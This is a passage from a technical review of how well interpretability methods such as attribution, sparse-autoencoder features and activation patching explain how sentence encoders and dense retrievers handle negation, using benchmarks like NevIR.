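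Attribution methods are often closer to the second situation. DecompX and BiLRP, for example, hold the same parts of the encoder fixed. *Explainable AI needs formalization* reviews evidence that gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation, SHAP, LIME and integrated gradients share a weakness. They all attribute importance to suppressor variables, which have no statistical association with the target but help a model cancel noise. Suppose one input is relevance plus noise and another is the noise alone. The best model subtracts the second input from the first, so the second input gets an attribution although it is unrelated to relevance.

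This attribution is correct in that changing the noise input does change the output. It is wrong only if read as evidence that the input is related to relevance. Comparing the five methods would not expose that mistake, because they agree, including pixel flipping, a removal test for images.

The evidence on negation is more varied, which strengthens Opitz and colleagues' case. The ranking benchmark uses only scores, so errors in how gradients or relevance pass through the layers can't affect it. The study of synthetic sentences is weaker support because its main finding, as Opitz and colleagues summarise it, is that shared nouns affect similarity more than shared predicates do. That bears on negation only indirectly.

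### Attributions to "not"

Möller and colleagues took 87 sentences with a simple "not" from a sentence-similarity test set and paired each with the same sentence without the negation. They added up the attributions to "not" in each pair. A negative total means the word counted against the match, as it did for "you are not disclosing key info". Only about 16% of the totals were negative in the off-the-shelf model, and about 9% in the exact model. In 90% of cases, "not" accounted for less than 8% of the prediction in the off-the-shelf model and less than 14% in the exact one.

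The researchers also built sentence pairs from 23 sets of adjectives, such as "This house is pretty" paired with either "This house is beautiful" or "This house is ugly". Opposites got lower attributions than synonyms, but rarely negative ones. Both results suggest that the models mostly ignore polarity, and Möller and colleagues take the first as further evidence that sentence encoders mostly ignore negation.

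The signs don't settle this, however. Both models use cosine similarity, so a sentence compared with itself scores exactly 1, the maximum. If two sentences differ only in "not", deleting the word raises the score to 1, so a deletion test would never give "not" a positive attribution. Yet integrated Jacobians did so for most pairs. The two methods measure different things, since deletion compares the sentence with a shorter sentence and integrated Jacobians compare it with padding.

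Deleting "not" wouldn't show that the model represents negation, because almost any extra word lowers a perfect score. Replacing "not" with another word is a fairer test. If "you are now disclosing key info" is as far from "you are disclosing key info" as "you are not disclosing key info" is, the score reflects the extra word but not the reversal of meaning.

Contextualisation adds to the uncertainty. Möller and colleagues computed these attributions at layer 9, by which point the vector for "disclosing" may already contain information from "not". The word "not" could therefore have a large effect on the score even if the attribution at its position is small.

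### Ranking documents that differ in a negation

*NevIR* (2023) tests how a model ranks two documents that differ in a negation, such as "The box is locked" and "The box is unlocked". Each pair comes with two queries, one matching each document, and the model has to rank the matching document first for both.

For a dense retriever with query embeddings $q_1$ and $q_2$ and document embeddings $d_1$ and $d_2$, this requires

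$$q_1\cdot(d_1-d_2) > 0 \quad\text{and}\quad q_2\cdot(d_1-d_2) < 0$$

Random ordering succeeds a quarter of the time. A retriever that prefers the same document for both queries gets one right and fails the item, so a retriever whose order never responds to the negation scores 0%, not 25%. Van den Elsen, Barkhof and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducing NevIR*, repeated the test with newer models:

| Model | Type | Both queries correct |
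|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF | Keyword matching | 2.0% |
| DRAGON | Dense | 6.8% |
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | Dense | 8.1% |
| ColBERTv2 | Token vectors | 12.8% |
| gte-Qwen2-7B-instruct | Dense | 19.0% |
| text-embedding-3-large | Dense | 22.6% |
| GritLM-7B | Dense | 39.0% |
| MonoT5-3B | Cross-encoder | 50.6% |
| jina-reranker-v2 | Cross-encoder | 65.2% |
| o3-mini | Language model that reorders a list | 77.3% |

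People get nearly all the items right. Möller and colleagues used all-mpnet-base-v2 as their off-the-shelf model, so here an attribution method and a ranking test give consistent results for the same model. The ranking test also shows that the weakness changes which document comes first, which no attribution to "not" could have shown.

The weakness also varies among the dense retrievers in the table. GritLM-7B scored well above chance and ahead of several cross-encoders, including MonoT5-base at 34.9%. Encoding the two texts separately therefore can't be the whole cause, although the best results came from models that read them together.

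Training on similar items helps, but the improvement is narrower than one would expect if the model had learned what negation means. When van den Elsen and colleagues fine-tuned a dense retriever on *NevIR*, its accuracy rose from 11.1% to 50.1%. The retriever didn't improve on ExcluIR, a benchmark of queries that exclude something, such as a request for Dutch flowers other than tulips. It also became poor at ordinary web search, where it sometimes ranked pages about the wrong famous person higher. Using a checkpoint from a different point in training lowered *NevIR* accuracy by only 1.2 points and did much less damage to web search. The retriever may have learned something about negated documents that doesn't carry over to exclusions in queries, or it may have learned regularities of the benchmark.

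### Newer retrievers and a test without a right answer

*Coverage Under Contradiction* (Abrishamchian, Yang and colleagues, October 2026) tested Qwen3-Embedding-8B and a small Jina v5 model on a much larger collection. A language model edited documents to contradict one of their original claims, which gave 63,372 pairs. In one document, the statement that a child's white blood cell count "will return to normal" became "often remains elevated".

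The researchers then compared the scores of original and edited documents for the same search topic when the retriever ranked both in its top 1,000. When the edit changed less than 2% of the characters, BM25 scored the original higher in 83.9% of pairs, Qwen3 in 58.1% and Jina in 56.3%. Across all edits, the median score difference was about 0.01 for both dense retrievers.

Abrishamchian and colleagues conclude that the dense retrievers can't reliably tell a document from its negation. The small differences support this to some extent, but the percentages don't. The original topics were used, and they didn't specify either version of the claim, so both documents could be relevant and the lack of a consistent preference isn't an error. BM25's result isn't a sign of better understanding, because BM25 counts words and its preference most likely comes from edits that removed words shared with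 the topic.

The edits are also imperfect. Two people checked 120 pairs, and one found that the edited document no longer supported the original claim in 88% of them, while the other found this in only 58%. Some of the small score differences may therefore come from edited documents that still supported the original claim. Testing whether these retrievers choose correctly would require queries that ask for one version of each pair, as in *NevIR*.

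### Negation in the embedding but not in the ranking

A poor ranking doesn't show that the embedding lacks the information. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) examined models that encode images and captions separately and compare their embeddings, as dense retrievers do. It subtracted the embedding of a concept from the embedding of its negation, for example "dog" from "not dog". The difference was 31% as long as an embedding and pointed in a similar direction for different concepts (average cosine 0.62). Ranking images by this difference alone put an image without the concept above one with it about 70% of the time.

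Negation was therefore present in the text embeddings and pointed the right way, but the full score didn't make proper use of it. The arithmetic shows how this can happen. With $\Delta$ as the difference between the two text embeddings,

$$s(\text{not dog}, d) = s(\text{dog}, d) + \Delta\cdot d$$

Suppose images with a dog score 0.08 higher than images without one for "dog", and the second term favours images without a dog by 0.03. Images with a dog still score 0.05 higher for "not dog".

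*NSFL* (2026) strengthens the second term. For a negated query $q_2$ and its plain version $q_1$, it replaces the score with

$$2s(q_2,d) - s(q_1,d)$$

If the wrong document leads by 0.03 for the plain query and by 0.01 for the negated one, its new lead is 2 × 0.01 − 0.03 = −0.01, so the right document now comes first. On *NevIR*, this raised the share of items with both queries correct by 19 to 25 percentage points.

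That is good evidence that the embeddings contain more information about negation than the ordinary ranking shows, but the benchmark's design may account for part of the gain. The two queries always require opposite orders, so exaggerating any difference between them, even a random one, will sometimes produce a correct reversal by chance. Subtracting the score of a reworded negated query, instead of the plain query's score, would show how often this happens.

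Reacting strongly to negation doesn't prove that a model uses it correctly either. In *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026), all six language models were above 95% in sensitivity to negation, yet Qwen3 was right on 64.0% of negated prompts, compared with 88.7% of plain ones. The models were predicting the next word, not scoring relevance, but many current retrievers start from language models like these.

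### Explaining a score with sparse features

Some researchers explain scores with features of the embedding instead of words. They find these features with a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild a vector from a few directions in a large dictionary. Each direction is a feature, and a language model can suggest a label for it from the texts that activate it most.

*Xetrieval* (Cai, Bai and colleagues, 2026) explains a relevance score by listing the features active in both the query and the document. Because some of a document's meaning may be hard to extract from its embedding, three small networks use that embedding to predict the embeddings of a summary, a statement of the document's purpose, and a set of questions and answers. A feature also counts if it is active in one of these predicted embeddings.

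One example pairs a query about Marx's account of profit with a passage on surplus value. An ordinary sparse autoencoder found shared features with vague labels, such as "Detailed explanations of concepts", while Xetrieval found the much more informative "Surplus value and capitalist profit". But this feature was inactive in the passage's own embedding and appeared only in the predicted versions, so the label might describe what a summary of the passage would contain rather than what the retriever had matched.

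Cai and colleagues address this by intervening on the original embedding. With $z$ as the document's embedding, $b$ as a constant vector from the autoencoder, and $\Pi_S$ as a projection onto the directions of the selected features, they erase those features by computing

$$z^{\setminus S} = z - \Pi_S(z - b)$$

They then compute the cosine with the unchanged query. In tests with the retriever e5-large, erasing Xetrieval's features lowered the score on all seven datasets, and the average drop was larger than when the same number of features was erased from the ordinary autoencoder. Keeping only the selected features raised the score. Erasing features that were active in the document but not shared with the query raised the score, and keeping only those features lowered it.

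This is stronger evidence than a plausible list of labels because it shows that the selected directions affect the score, but the labels could still be wrong. For a query at (1, 0) and a document at (0.8, 0.6), the cosine is 0.8. Erasing the document's first coordinate lowers it to 0, and erasing the second raises it to 1. Any direction close to the query's would pass the test, whatever its label. Cai and colleagues test the labels separately by having a language model use them to predict which texts activate a feature. Xetrieval's labels again did better than the ordinary autoencoder's.

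The intervention also comes after the encoder has finished. It can show that a direction associated with surplus value contributes to the match, but not whether the encoder derived that topic from the passage's argument or from the words "surplus value".

### Attributions to internal features

Researchers can also attribute a model's output to the features of a sparse autoencoder placed inside it. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, tested how well such attributions predict the effect of changing the features. They used film reviews and took features from the seventh layer of GPT-2 Small, a language model with 124 million parameters. For 116 of these features, they compared the attributions with the change in the model's output when they increased the feature, a method called steering.

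In the main comparison, the rank correlation between attribution and the size of the steering effect was only 0.28 for both SHAP and integrated gradients. Neither method predicted whether steering would make the output more positive or more negative. The attribution methods correlated much more strongly with one another, at 0.42 to 0.80. This is direct evidence against treating their agreement as independent confirmation.

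The comparison was somewhat unfair to the attributions because they explained a small classifier that Xie and Al-Moubayed had trained on the features, while the steering effect was the change in GPT-2's score for "wonderful" relative to "awful" as the next word. Some of the disagreement may come from differences between the classifier and GPT-2. A study of a retriever could avoid this by using the relevance score both to compute the attributions and to measure the steering effect.

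In a further test, the researchers edited sentences and checked how often the attributions ranked a feature whose activity had changed above one whose activity had not. The rate was 79% when they inserted a clause that expressed a sentiment, but 52%, barely better than chance, when they deleted a sentiment word. If retrievers behave similarly, attributions will be least useful for explaining low scores caused by something missing from the document.

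### Changing the encoder's internal activations

Activation patching can test the steps inside the encoder. The researcher runs the encoder on two texts and saves its internal vectors. They then run the first text again, but replace the vector at one layer and position with the saved vector from the second text, and let the remaining layers continue as usual. The result is the share of the difference in score that the replacement carries over:

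$$\frac{s_{\text{patched}} - s_{\text{first}}}{s_{\text{second}} - s_{\text{first}}}$$

Suppose that, for a query about an open box, "The box is locked" scores 0.62 and "The box is unlocked" scores 0.70. If replacing one vector in the first document with its counterpart from the second raises the first score to 0.68, the replacement closes a 0.75 share of the gap. That vector then carries most of the information that distinguishes the two documents for this query. As a control, the researcher can instead substitute the vector from a rewording such as "The box is shut". If this raises the score just as much, the vector carries something other than the negation.

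Replacing the *Frankenstein* query's internal vectors with those from a query about the author of *Dracula* should favour the Dublin page, whether the retriever represents Stoker or simply associates *Dracula* with Dublin. A better comparison uses *The Last Man*, another novel by Shelley. If the encoder has replaced the title with the author by a certain layer, exchanging the vectors of the two Shelley queries at that layer should hardly change the London page's score, even though exchanging the titles in the input changes the early layers a great deal. Replacing a Shelley query's vectors with the *Dracula* query's at the same layer should change the score substantially. The result would have to hold for many authors, including some whose birthplaces rarely appear in the same texts as their books.

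Testing every layer and position this way takes many runs. Attribution patching estimates the effects from gradients with much less computation, so it can help to choose which vectors to replace, but the estimates still need to be confirmed by replacing those vectors. If replacing a vector changes nothing, that is only weak evidence that the encoder doesn't use the information in it, because the same information may reach the embedding through another position.
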